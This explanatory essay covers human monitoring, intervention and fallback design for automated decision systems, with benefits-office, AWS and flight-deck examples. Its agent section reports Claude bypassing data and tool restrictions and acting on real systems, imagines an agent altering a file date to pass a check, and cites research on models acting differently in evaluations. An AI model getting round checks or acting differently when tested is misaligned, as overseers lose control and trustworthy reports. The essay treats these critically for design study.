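# Human intervention and monitoring when automated decision systems run in degraded conditions

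## Automated decisions, degraded conditions and human oversight

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person making each one. Banks use such systems to block suspicious card payments, investment firms to place trades, carmakers to brake and steer vehicles, and governments to award benefits. Some use machine learning models trained on data, while many only apply rules that people wrote years ago.

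Official definitions can be wider. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must also count software that only scores an applicant or summarises a file while an officer makes the decision. The guide leaves out software that applies a plain legal test, such as a minimum age of 18, on the ground that it replaces no judgement. That exclusion is not much use for studying breakdowns, since an age check working from corrupted birth dates will turn away the wrong people even if it involves no judgement. The line between deciding and advising is also blurry. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if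 it ran on its own.

### When conditions degrade

The designers of an automated decision system assume that data will arrive on time, parts will work, links will stay up, demand will stay within limits, and the world will look roughly as it did in testing. Conditions are degraded when at least one of these assumptions does not hold.

- Missing or stale data. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. Some people flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border. The data matching flagged them as possibly non-resident, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).
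- A failed component. A self-driving car loses a sensor, one of the cases that Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give of a system that may need a driver to take over.
- Lost communications. A driverless delivery van enters a tunnel and loses the mobile link to the staff who answer its queries.
- Circumstances unlike those tested. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS puts this down to lighting and obstacles of a kind that were scarce in the training data.
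- Overload. In an appeal that The National Archives publish, a claimant argued that the online system for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, was so overloaded in the first days of lockdown that it counted in law as inoperative. A judge found the point arguable enough to let the appeal go ahead.

The EDPS considers it wrong to assume, as organisations tend to, that a system in degraded conditions will stay within the conditions its designers had in mind or will hand over to a person when it meets something unusual. A program can calculate that its answer is very uncertain and still issue it if nobody built a step that sends uncertain cases elsewhere. If designers do build that step, it leads to a fallback, which is whatever the system switches to when normal operation is no longer justified: a stop, a simpler rule, a backup system or a person.

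### Watching and acting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into two processes, monitoring and intervention. Treating the two as one causes a good deal of confusion. The paper's framework grew out of a week-long seminar in 2025 and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It treats human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention is the action a person takes when monitoring reveals a risk. Both definitions were written for AI but work equally well for a system made of fixed rules.

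Their list of interventions includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining a model. Flagging doesn't fit well in this list because a flag changes nothing about what the system does until somebody acts on it, and in a breakdown that delay may be the whole problem. It is safer to keep the word "intervention" for human actions that change what the system does, namely correcting, stopping, approving and taking over.

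To monitor an automated decision system, people must have access to the relevant signs, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and an available action that would help. An organisation can easily meet the conditions for one without meeting those for the other. For example, an analyst may see a fault on a dashboard but have no permission to stop the run.

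Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight needs at least three layers, which they illustrate with examples from medical imaging. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient before it does harm. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors results across many patients and retrains the model when its accuracy drifts. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces regulations and contracts, for instance by ordering retraining after reading patient reports. The layers describe roles, so one person may fill several, and a person in one layer can pass a problem to another.

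HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, which combined data matching with staff work and was never fully automatic, had trouble in all three layers. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of continuing UK employment in payroll records before opening an enquiry, and that check removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout HMRC had only temporary staff available and judged the check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped, and lost the real-time layer. The Home Office was also now matching absences over five years instead of the pilot's twelve months. HMRC did not notice this change at first because the overall match rate looked the same. The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing had no remit over how HMRC ran its enquiries. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payment each time, and the National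 Audit Office estimates that 59% of the cases ended with the claimant confirmed as eligible or removed after a payroll check.

Gaube and colleagues give three aims for human oversight, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, in which a person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. This is harder because the system may give no sign of trouble. The third, which they call synergy, is for people to override the wrong outputs and keep the right ones, so that person and system together perform better than either would alone.

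The third calls for caution. The EDPS lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as a flawed assumption, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing expected an automatic system to adjust the stabiliser while pilots dealt with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training and information to override the system reliably when it pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that oversight cannot make up for bad design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production.

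The framework describes oversight, and the evidence for it is also descriptive. The researchers filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding this risk on paper is useful, but it doesn't show whether the template reduces harm.

### In, on and out of the loop

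Much of the writing on oversight instead describes where people stand relative to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Out of the loop means that nobody is in a position to affect the decision while the system is making it. Some authors also place people "over the loop", who in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) set objectives and review aggregate performance. By that paper's account, approving every decision is the strongest and slowest arrangement and becomes rubber-stamping at high volume, while aggregate review can handle the volume but catches harm to individuals late.

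Practitioners who contributed to *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that having a human in the loop is today's default, and they widely expected a move to having a human on the loop. One of them, talking about the energy industry, described building up confidence and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human".

People use these labels loosely. "In the loop" can refer to a worker whose answer the software needs before it can proceed, or to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation but never does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes defining the labels by the person's causal role rather than by the spatial metaphor. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, modify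 or override them. On this account, having to approve a decision differs in kind from being able to veto it, though the two may feel similar to the person at the screen. The older ten-level scales of automation treat this difference as one more step.

Someone on the loop may be able to act before a decision takes effect, or may only review the logs afterwards and improve later decisions. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) read records of students' chats with an AI and comment on its answers, so they are on the loop but act only afterwards. A person can also set limits beforehand. For example, a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone may have adjusted how sensitive it is. The same car may require the driver to confirm every lane change, which puts them in the loop for that task, but only allow them to override its choice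 of route.

Baum and Laux's definitions come closest to settling what happens when nobody responds. At a gate the process waits, and with a switch the default path runs. If benefit claims are waiting at a gate and the officer is off sick, claimants go without money, and for a family due to be paid that day the delay is hard to tell from a refusal. Gates often have a time limit, too. Suppose the software decides any claim the officer hasn't approved within 24 hours. By the strict definition the officer is then on the loop, because a decision is made regardless, but the office may well still describe them as in the loop. Neither label specifies the timeout action, which is what the system does if nobody responds within the time allowed, so claimants can't tell from the label whether an expired claim will be paid or refused.

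Silence is also ambiguous. When a process needs no sign-off, an officer who examines a decision and lets it run affects the process no differently from an officer who is absent. Baum and Laux rightly regard the first officer as doing much of the work of oversight, but the software receives no input from either.

An oversight arrangement that was once adequate can become inadequate when the system's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car whose failsafe is to pull over and await instructions. This relies on somebody noticing that the car has stopped, which may not happen once the operator uses it for deliveries with nobody inside, even though the arrangement would still have the same label. They conclude that whoever deploys a system has to argue, risk by risk, that its supervision is sufficient, and that pointing to a human in the loop does not show this.

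### A benefits office with a stale feed

A hypothetical benefits office decides about 6,000 claims a day. At six each morning it receives a file of claimants' incomes from the tax authority. Software compares each income with a threshold and approves or refuses the claim, and the payments go out at two in the afternoon. One morning the file arrives on time and in the right format, but it contains last month's figures. The software runs without crashing and refuses the claim of a woman who lost her job three weeks ago, because the file still shows her salary. It also pays a man who started work two weeks ago, because the file shows no salary for him, and the office will later want that money back.

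The office is invented, but Universal Credit depends on a similar feed. Employers report pay to HMRC, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) four times a day, the last at around nine in the evening. Revenuebenefits' *RTI and Universal Credit* gives the example of an employee whose employer reports at ten at night on the last day of the monthly assessment period. The DWP receives the figure a day late, so the first month's award assumes no earnings and the next month's may count two salaries.

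Under the DWP's guidance, *Real Time Information*, the department makes a payment based on nil earnings when expected earnings do not arrive through the feed. If there is still nothing by the end of the following monthly period, it suspends the claim until someone reports the earnings. If the claimant turns out to have had earnings in the first month, the department treats the difference between what it paid and what was due as an overpayment.

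Officials can make exceptions to the rule. If an IT failure is the cause, the department may ask claimants to report their own earnings, though Revenuebenefits finds it unclear how officials apply the exceptions in practice. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, software automatically corrects most cases of a related problem, two salaries arriving in one month, and staff intervene manually in the irregular cases it misses.

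The imagined office has to settle the same matters before its own bad morning, and they come down to three questions.

1. Who is told? A message might go to the engineer who looks after the feed, to the caseworkers, to the claimants, or to nobody, since the file looked normal. Such a message is a notification if the system's next step does not depend on a reply.
2. Who must act? The office could let the software carry on while staff look into the problem. It could also hold every claim until a named person releases it, which would make the intervention a required one.
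3. What happens if nobody does? At two o'clock the 6,000 decisions either take effect on last month's figures, or wait, or give way to some other rule, such as paying each existing claimant the same as last time. Each choice puts the cost of the fault on different people.

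## How a system detects a fault and chooses a fallback

The benefits office's software treated a month-old income file as current, so it refused a claim from a woman who had lost her job. To prevent this, someone would have had to write a check on the age of the data, decide how old is too old, and specify what the software should do with the day's claims if the file fails the check. This has to be done before a fault occurs, because a program that applies fixed rules can only respond in ways already written into it.

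### From signal to permission to resume

A fallback starts from a signal, a measurement that changes when there is a fault. The newest pay date in the file is a better signal here than the file's arrival time or format, which were both normal despite the fault. A threshold turns the measurement into a yes or a no, for instance by requiring the newest pay date to be at most three days old. The trigger is the rule that links a failed check to a change of mode, in which the software stops deciding claims from the file and does something else. Recovery restores the conditions that normal operation relies on, in this case by obtaining the right file. Permission to resume determines who or what may then switch normal operation back on.

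*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, lists five things designers should specify for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is easy to forget. If the office sent its payments at 2 p.m. and ran its date check at 3 p.m., it would identify the fault correctly but too late to stop the payments.

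A system can change mode in stages. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a breach of a hard threshold should narrow what the system may do, that persistent breaches should switch it to a conservative policy, and that in a lasting high-risk state a person should have to authorise each commitment. In the paper's supply-chain example, a spike in delivery times makes the software fall back on a simple restocking formula. The paper also calls for a log of every escalation that records the state, trigger, action and reason. A staged response suits supply chains, where trouble builds over hours or weeks, but is less useful to the benefits office, where one bad file affects every claim at once and all payments go out at two.

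Dai and colleagues point out that setting the threshold involves a trade-off between missed faults, false alarms, slow detection and the workload of human reviewers. If the office tightened its limit from three days to one, the check would fail after most weekends, when few employers pay anyone, and staff would get used to dismissing the alarm.

Designers seem to give less thought to how a system returns to normal operation than to how it enters a fallback. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Eighteen concern how a robot enters a safe mode, for example by making a protective stop or asking the operator to take control when it exceeds a safety threshold. Only four concern who may start or restart it. One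 of those, from ISO, allows autonomous operation to resume after a failure only when somebody deliberately restarts the robot from outside the space it shares with people. The counts depend on which documents the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence of neglect, but the restart rule is worth adopting. If a second income file reaches the office at eleven and passes the date check, the software could restart by itself, but nobody would yet know why the first file was wrong or whether the second has another defect that the date check cannot detect.

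### What each fallback preserves

The choice of fallback depends on what the organisation most wants to protect while the fault lasts.

| Fallback | At the benefits office | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The software decides no claims until the feed works | Freedom from new errors | The whole service, including claims that don't turn on income |
| Hold the case | Claims that depend on the file wait and the rest go ahead | Accuracy for the held claims, service for the others | Time, for the people whose claims wait |
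| Conservative rule | Existing claimants get the same amount as last time | Continuity of payment | Accuracy for anyone whose circumstances have changed |
| Backup system or model | The software takes incomes from a second source | Speed and volume | Often some accuracy, and everything if the backup has the same fault |
| Hand to a person | A caseworker checks payslips or rings the employer | Judgement, and access to facts outside the file | Speed and staff time |

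Stopping is often the safe choice for software that moves money, but a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot can do harm by stopping abruptly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore treats the safest available state as specific to the task, so the robot may need to put down its load or retreat before it stops. A benefits office that stops payments also does harm, though more slowly than the robot would.

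"Conservative" has to be defined just as carefully. The seemingly cautious choice of paying everyone the same as last month repeats the stale file's errors, because those payments were based on the same old incomes the file contains. The man who started work two weeks ago is still overpaid, and the woman who lost her job still gets nothing if she had no payment last month. The office's only gain over the undetected fault is that it knows these payments are provisional and can correct them. An official guarding the budget might call it more conservative to pay nobody, so whoever writes the rule has to say which loss it is meant to limit.

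A backup helps only if whatever caused the fault doesn't affect it too. When Britain's flight-plan processing failed in 2023, the backup ran the same software as the primary system and stopped for the same reason. Dai and colleagues object for a similar reason to using one AI model to check another in a hospital, because the second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots, and it doesn't contain the hospital's own constraints. They would put the safeguard outside the language model, in statistical monitoring and explicit decision rules.

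An automatic backup starts only if its trigger recognises the fault. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had built its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if requests to that system failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the system returned invalid answers during the outage of October 2025, which did not trigger the bypass. For nearly three hours, the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. A benefits office has the same weakness if it tests only whether a file has arrived and not whether the data in it is valid.

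### When a person should decide

Handing a case to a person costs something, and a simple comparison shows when it is worth the cost. Suppose the machine will get a particular claim wrong with probability p, and an error causes a loss L. Letting the machine decide then has an expected cost of p·L. A caseworker also makes mistakes, with probability q, so the expected loss from the caseworker's errors is q·L. On top of that come c, the cost of the review, and d, the cost of the delay. The office should send the claim to a person when

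p·L > c + d + q·L

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold directly: p has to exceed q + (c + d)/L.

If an error costs £1,000, a review costs £10 and caseworkers get 2% of claims wrong, a caseworker's expected cost is £30 per claim (£10 for the review and £20 for errors). Delay adds nothing because caseworkers finish before two o'clock. The threshold for p, the machine's chance of error, is therefore 3%, which is the caseworkers' 2% error rate plus 1% for the review (£10 divided by £1,000). When p is 1%, the machine's expected cost is £10, so the machine should decide the claim. When p is 8%, its expected cost is £80, so a caseworker should decide.

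The threshold never drops below q, however large L becomes. It is still 2.01% with £100,000 at stake, because a reviewer who errs more often than the machine adds errors, and those errors do more harm when more is at stake. By this rule, high stakes justify human review only where the person is better at the decision than the machine, though there may be other reasons for human review, such as a legal right to it.

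Delay can matter as much as accuracy. If waiting costs a claimant £50, the threshold rises to 8%. The claim clearly belonged with a caseworker before, but now the choice is about even.

The loss also depends on the kind of error. The office can recover some of an overpayment, so a wrong approval might cost £200, which puts the threshold at 7%. A wrong refusal that leads to missed rent might cost £3,000, which puts it at about 2.3%. An office that applied these thresholds would send doubtful refusals to staff and let the software decide many equally doubtful approvals.

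The least reliable number is probably q, the caseworkers' error rate, because 2% is realistic only if they have good information. On the morning of the stale file, a caseworker who looks up the claimant's income on the office system sees the same old salary and may well be wrong 8% of the time too. The threshold would then be 9%, and reviewing a claim on which the machine has an 8% error rate would waste £10. Handing cases to people works as a fallback when they can consult something the fault has not affected, such as a payslip. The threshold also holds only if every review costs the same, which stops being true once the staff run out of hours.

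### When the reported error rate is wrong

The rule depends on the true value of p, but the software has only an estimate. Suppose the estimate is still 1%, from last year's audit, but the stale file has raised the true rate to 8%. The software follows the rule, compares 1% with the 3% threshold, and keeps every claim without warning anyone. Over the day it makes about 480 wrong decisions instead of the usual 60. The expected loss is £80 a claim, compared with £30 for well-informed caseworkers, a difference of £300,000 over 6,000 claims if the office had enough caseworkers.

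Many machine learning systems calculate a confidence score for each case, but these scores can miss a fault such as a stale income file. Developers call the scores calibrated if about one in a hundred cases with a stated 1% chance of error turns out wrong, and they check this on a sample of past cases. The figures in a stale file no longer reliably match people's real incomes, but they look ordinary, so the model computes much the same confidence from them as in any other month.

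For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* limits the use of statistical evidence, including calibrated uncertainty, to conditions in which the sampling and the distribution of cases remain valid. Dai and colleagues likewise want an AI system's decision rights to depend on monitoring while it runs and on readiness to override it, "not model confidence alone". These two works, one a survey and the other a conceptual paper, give good reasons to distrust a confidence score once the data have changed. Neither estimates how far wrong the score is likely to be, so the 8% here remains an assumption.

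The office can get an independent estimate of the error rate by checking outcomes. If staff compare 100 randomly chosen claims with payslips each morning and catch every error among them, they should find about one error on a normal day and about eight when the true rate is 8%. If four or more errors trigger the fallback, the office will have a false alarm on roughly one normal morning in 54 and miss the fault on about one bad morning in 27. Lowering the trigger to three errors reduces the misses to about one in 89 but raises the false alarms to about one in 13. At £10 a claim, the check costs £1,000 a day, compared with a loss of £300,000. It would also catch faults that nobody anticipated when writing the date check.

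### Degradation without an alarm

Silent degradation is harder to notice than a crash because the quality of the output falls while the system appears to run normally. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2025, describes one case in unusual detail. Three infrastructure bugs had intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's model Claude since early August.

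The earliest fault began on 5 August, when some requests to one version, Sonnet 4, went to servers that engineers had configured for an upcoming feature for handling much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Some people were affected more than these percentages suggest, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

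Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers exposed the remaining bug in August 2025, when they removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Users did notice the problem, but in early August their complaints looked like the usual ones, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. No threshold was set for complaints, so nothing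 triggered a fallback. Anthropic deployed the fix for the misrouting on 4 September, thirty days after the bug appeared, and its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the whole problem as resolved on 17 September. The published percentages count affected requests and don't measure how much worse the answers were.

The company has since written evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also committed to continuously running quality evaluations on the live system, much like the benefits office's daily sample. It asked users to keep reporting bad answers because their reports had helped isolate the bugs.

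Deliberate fallbacks can be silent as well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected some requests, on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, to a less powerful model and told the user. For another class of requests, the model still answered, but Anthropic limited how useful the answer was without saying so (Fortune, 2026). The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. Within days it apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users who don't know they are getting a fallback can't discount the answer or look for a better one. User reports exposed the bugs of 2025, but secrecy makes such reports harder to interpret, because a user who gets a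 poor answer can't tell whether a fault or a policy caused it.

### Recovery that cannot repair itself

Engineers often build systems to recover without help. The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how an automatic recovery mechanism can destroy what it needs for recovery. The outage began in the automation that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely. DNS is the directory that computers use to turn a service's name into a network address.

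One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans specifying which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans from separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed. According to AWS, the fault occurred in five steps.

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
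2. Meanwhile another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up to delete old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main DynamoDB record and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, and it did not check again.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.
5. The missing plan left the records in an inconsistent state, and none of the three Enactors could apply another.

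The date check in step 1 is the same kind of safeguard as the benefits office's, and it failed because its result went out of date before the system acted on it. Three Enactors protected AWS against losing one, but all three depended on the same records, so recovery needed people. The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to the DNS records fifty minutes later and restored them at 2:25 a.m., but they also had to repair some of their own internal tools during the recovery.

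The database had recovered, but the system that manages AWS's physical servers had not. That system holds a short lease on each server and has to keep renewing the leases. Many had lapsed during the outage, and when the system tried to renew them all, there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress. Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 the leases were in place again.

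Later that morning, a fallback made things worse. Automatic health checks began to fail on healthy machines because the network settings for new servers were arriving late, so the failover mechanism took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched the automatic failover off at 9:36, which brought the healthy machines back, and switched it on again in the afternoon.

AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, the component that distributes traffic, can remove during a failover. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a similar limit on how many times a robot may attempt automatic recovery, because repeated attempts cause wear and delay and add to the burden on people.

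### Stopping at an obstacle or going around it

The programs in the AWS outage followed fixed procedures. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, can look for another way to finish the task when something blocks it. Suppose the benefits office has an agent load the morning file, and the date check rejects the file. The agent could stop and report the rejection. It could also change the date in the file, and then the check would pass and the payments would go out on time.

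Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during tests and internal work, Claude got around restrictions on data and on its own tools, and in other cases took actions on real systems that it should not have taken. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This restriction is imposed from outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model complying with a limit.

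Microsoft has proposed putting the preference for stopping into the model's own rules. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* requires a model to fail a task rather than evade a rule. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company published the draft on 14 September 2026 and intends it to guide development from 2027. The code covers the models that Microsoft builds in-house, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). So far it is a statement of intent, with no record of how models behave under it.

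A rule like this changes what counts as good performance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes "safe failure", in which the system leaves the task undone but keeps the situation safe and recoverable, from "unsafe success", in which it completes the task by breaking a constraint. Its main measure is the share of all trials that end in completion without an unacceptable violation. If an agent finishes 90 tasks out of 100 but bypasses a restriction in 15 of those 90, its completion rate is 90% and its safe-success rate is 75%. An office that tracked only completed runs would count the run with the altered date as a success. The survey also recommends that evaluators separate justified stops from unnecessary ones, since an agent that stops at every anomaly is safe but not very useful.

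Tests may not accurately predict which of these an agent will do in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A test score for stopping at obstacles therefore partly depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose, and these results suggest that it may understate how often the model stops in ordinary work.

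## The difference between notifying people and requiring them to act

When an agent stops at a rejected file and reports the problem to someone, how much the report matters depends on what happens if that person doesn't answer.

After sending a notification, the software continues without waiting for a response, while a required intervention pauses the normal process until a person acts or, in some systems, a timeout triggers an action such as a stop. A veto window is an intermediate option in which the software announces its planned action, allows a set time for objections, and proceeds if it receives none.

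The easiest way to classify a design is to ask what happens if nobody responds. If the normal process continues, the design doesn't require anyone to act, even if the message is marked "action required". The earlier example of software that decides any claim left unapproved for 24 hours is therefore a veto window. If the process waits or switches to a fallback, such as stopping, the design does require action, because normal operation depends on it.

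### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels between full human control and full computer control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the scale but grants that it is still widely influential. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the levels are roughly these:

1. The person decides and does everything without help.
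2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
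10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

At level 5, a benefit claim waits until an officer approves it. At level 6, the software pays the claim at two o'clock unless an officer objects first. At level 7, the officer receives a list of payments just after two, too late to prevent them but in time to correct them. At level 8, the payments are in a database that the officer can search.

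Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that a payment goes through, instead of being blocked, when nobody responds. The step from level 7 to level 8 matters more than it appears to, because at level 8 somebody has to suspect a problem and ask about it before they can learn of it, and nobody had a reason to ask on the morning of the stale income file.

The scale also leaves out the length of the wait. A veto window of eight hours and one of two seconds both count as level 6, although only the first gives an officer time to ring an employer. In a 2002 experiment, Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs with one that also made the repairs unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. People with the veto aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) say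 in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the result is hard to interpret because the fixed interval put the two groups under different time pressure and practice effects were strong.

A more common criticism is that a single number doesn't show which part of the task the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Manzey and colleagues call the overall amount of automation the "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. By this measure, an alarm that identifies the fault is more automated than a general alarm light, but less automated than a system that also recommends a response.

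Suppose an officer at the benefits office has to approve every decision before it takes effect. That is level 5 for the last stage, but the software still fetches and compares the incomes without any human involvement. On the bad morning, the fault was in the first stage, so the officer would see the woman's old salary on the approval screen and approve the refusal.

Shneiderman objects to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, because this implies that designers must give up one to get more of the other. He proposes two separate scales and argues that many systems can score high on both, as when a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags, act too fast for anyone to intervene, and for those he relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. His argument is conceptual, but the surgical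 robot example shows that the trade-off isn't universal.

### Warnings, alarms and pages

People who design alerts mostly classify them by what the recipient should do. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines three levels of alert for an airliner's flight deck in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). A warning is for conditions that require the crew to be aware and respond immediately. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. When the FAA proposed the rule in 2009, it added that conditions the crew need not be aware of should not trigger an alert.

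Chemical plants and refineries commonly follow ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. It defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that indicates to the operator a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). The definition in Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010) lacks the word "timely". The word is useful because, without a deadline, a designer cannot say when the operator has failed to respond. According to the consultancy exida's page *Alarm Management*, the signal must go to the operator, not just to an engineer or a manager, and there must be a defined response that would correct the condition. If no prompt response is needed, the condition should not have an alarm.

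Google's engineers apply a similar principle to computer services. Roggia's reading notes on the company's book about reliability engineering list three outputs of monitoring, which engineers usually call pages, tickets and logs. A page requires someone to act immediately, a ticket requires action within a few days, and a log is a record that nobody needs to read unless something else prompts them. The book's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* adds that every page should be actionable and should need intelligence to answer. Engineers should automate mechanical responses.

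| What the person should do | US flight decks | ISA-18.2 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond at once | Warning | Alarm | Page |
| Respond later | Caution | Alarm, if the response must still be prompt | Ticket |
| Be aware, and perhaps respond | Advisory | No alarm | No exact equivalent |
| Nothing for now | No alert | No alarm, though the system may log the event | Log |

None of these categories specifies what the machine does if the person fails to respond. A red warning obliges the pilots to act, but the aircraft flies on even if they don't, so in the strict sense even the most urgent warning is a notification. "Required" can mean that people ought to act or that the process cannot continue until they do. An organisation that confuses the two may believe it has a safeguard when it has only issued an instruction.

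The classifications help keep messages credible. Google's Bigtable, a data storage service, once sent emails as its performance neared a target and pages when it missed the target. Engineers spent so much time sorting through these alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed the target and turned off the email alerts, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults. This is Google's own account, not a controlled comparison, but the reasoning is sound because an email that nobody has time to read takes up attention without making a response more likely.

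### A request with a deadline

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) also specifies what the machine must do. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand.

1. The system detects a reason to hand over. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For unexpected roadworks or a fault, it must ask on detection.
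2. It issues the demand and suspends any film or other distraction on the car's own screens. It keeps driving, and it may slow down, but normally it may not stop.
3. It escalates the demand after four seconds at the latest.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It may start the manoeuvre immediately if the system or the car has a severe failure.
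5. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming to decelerate by no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which could be the hard shoulder. A car that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane.
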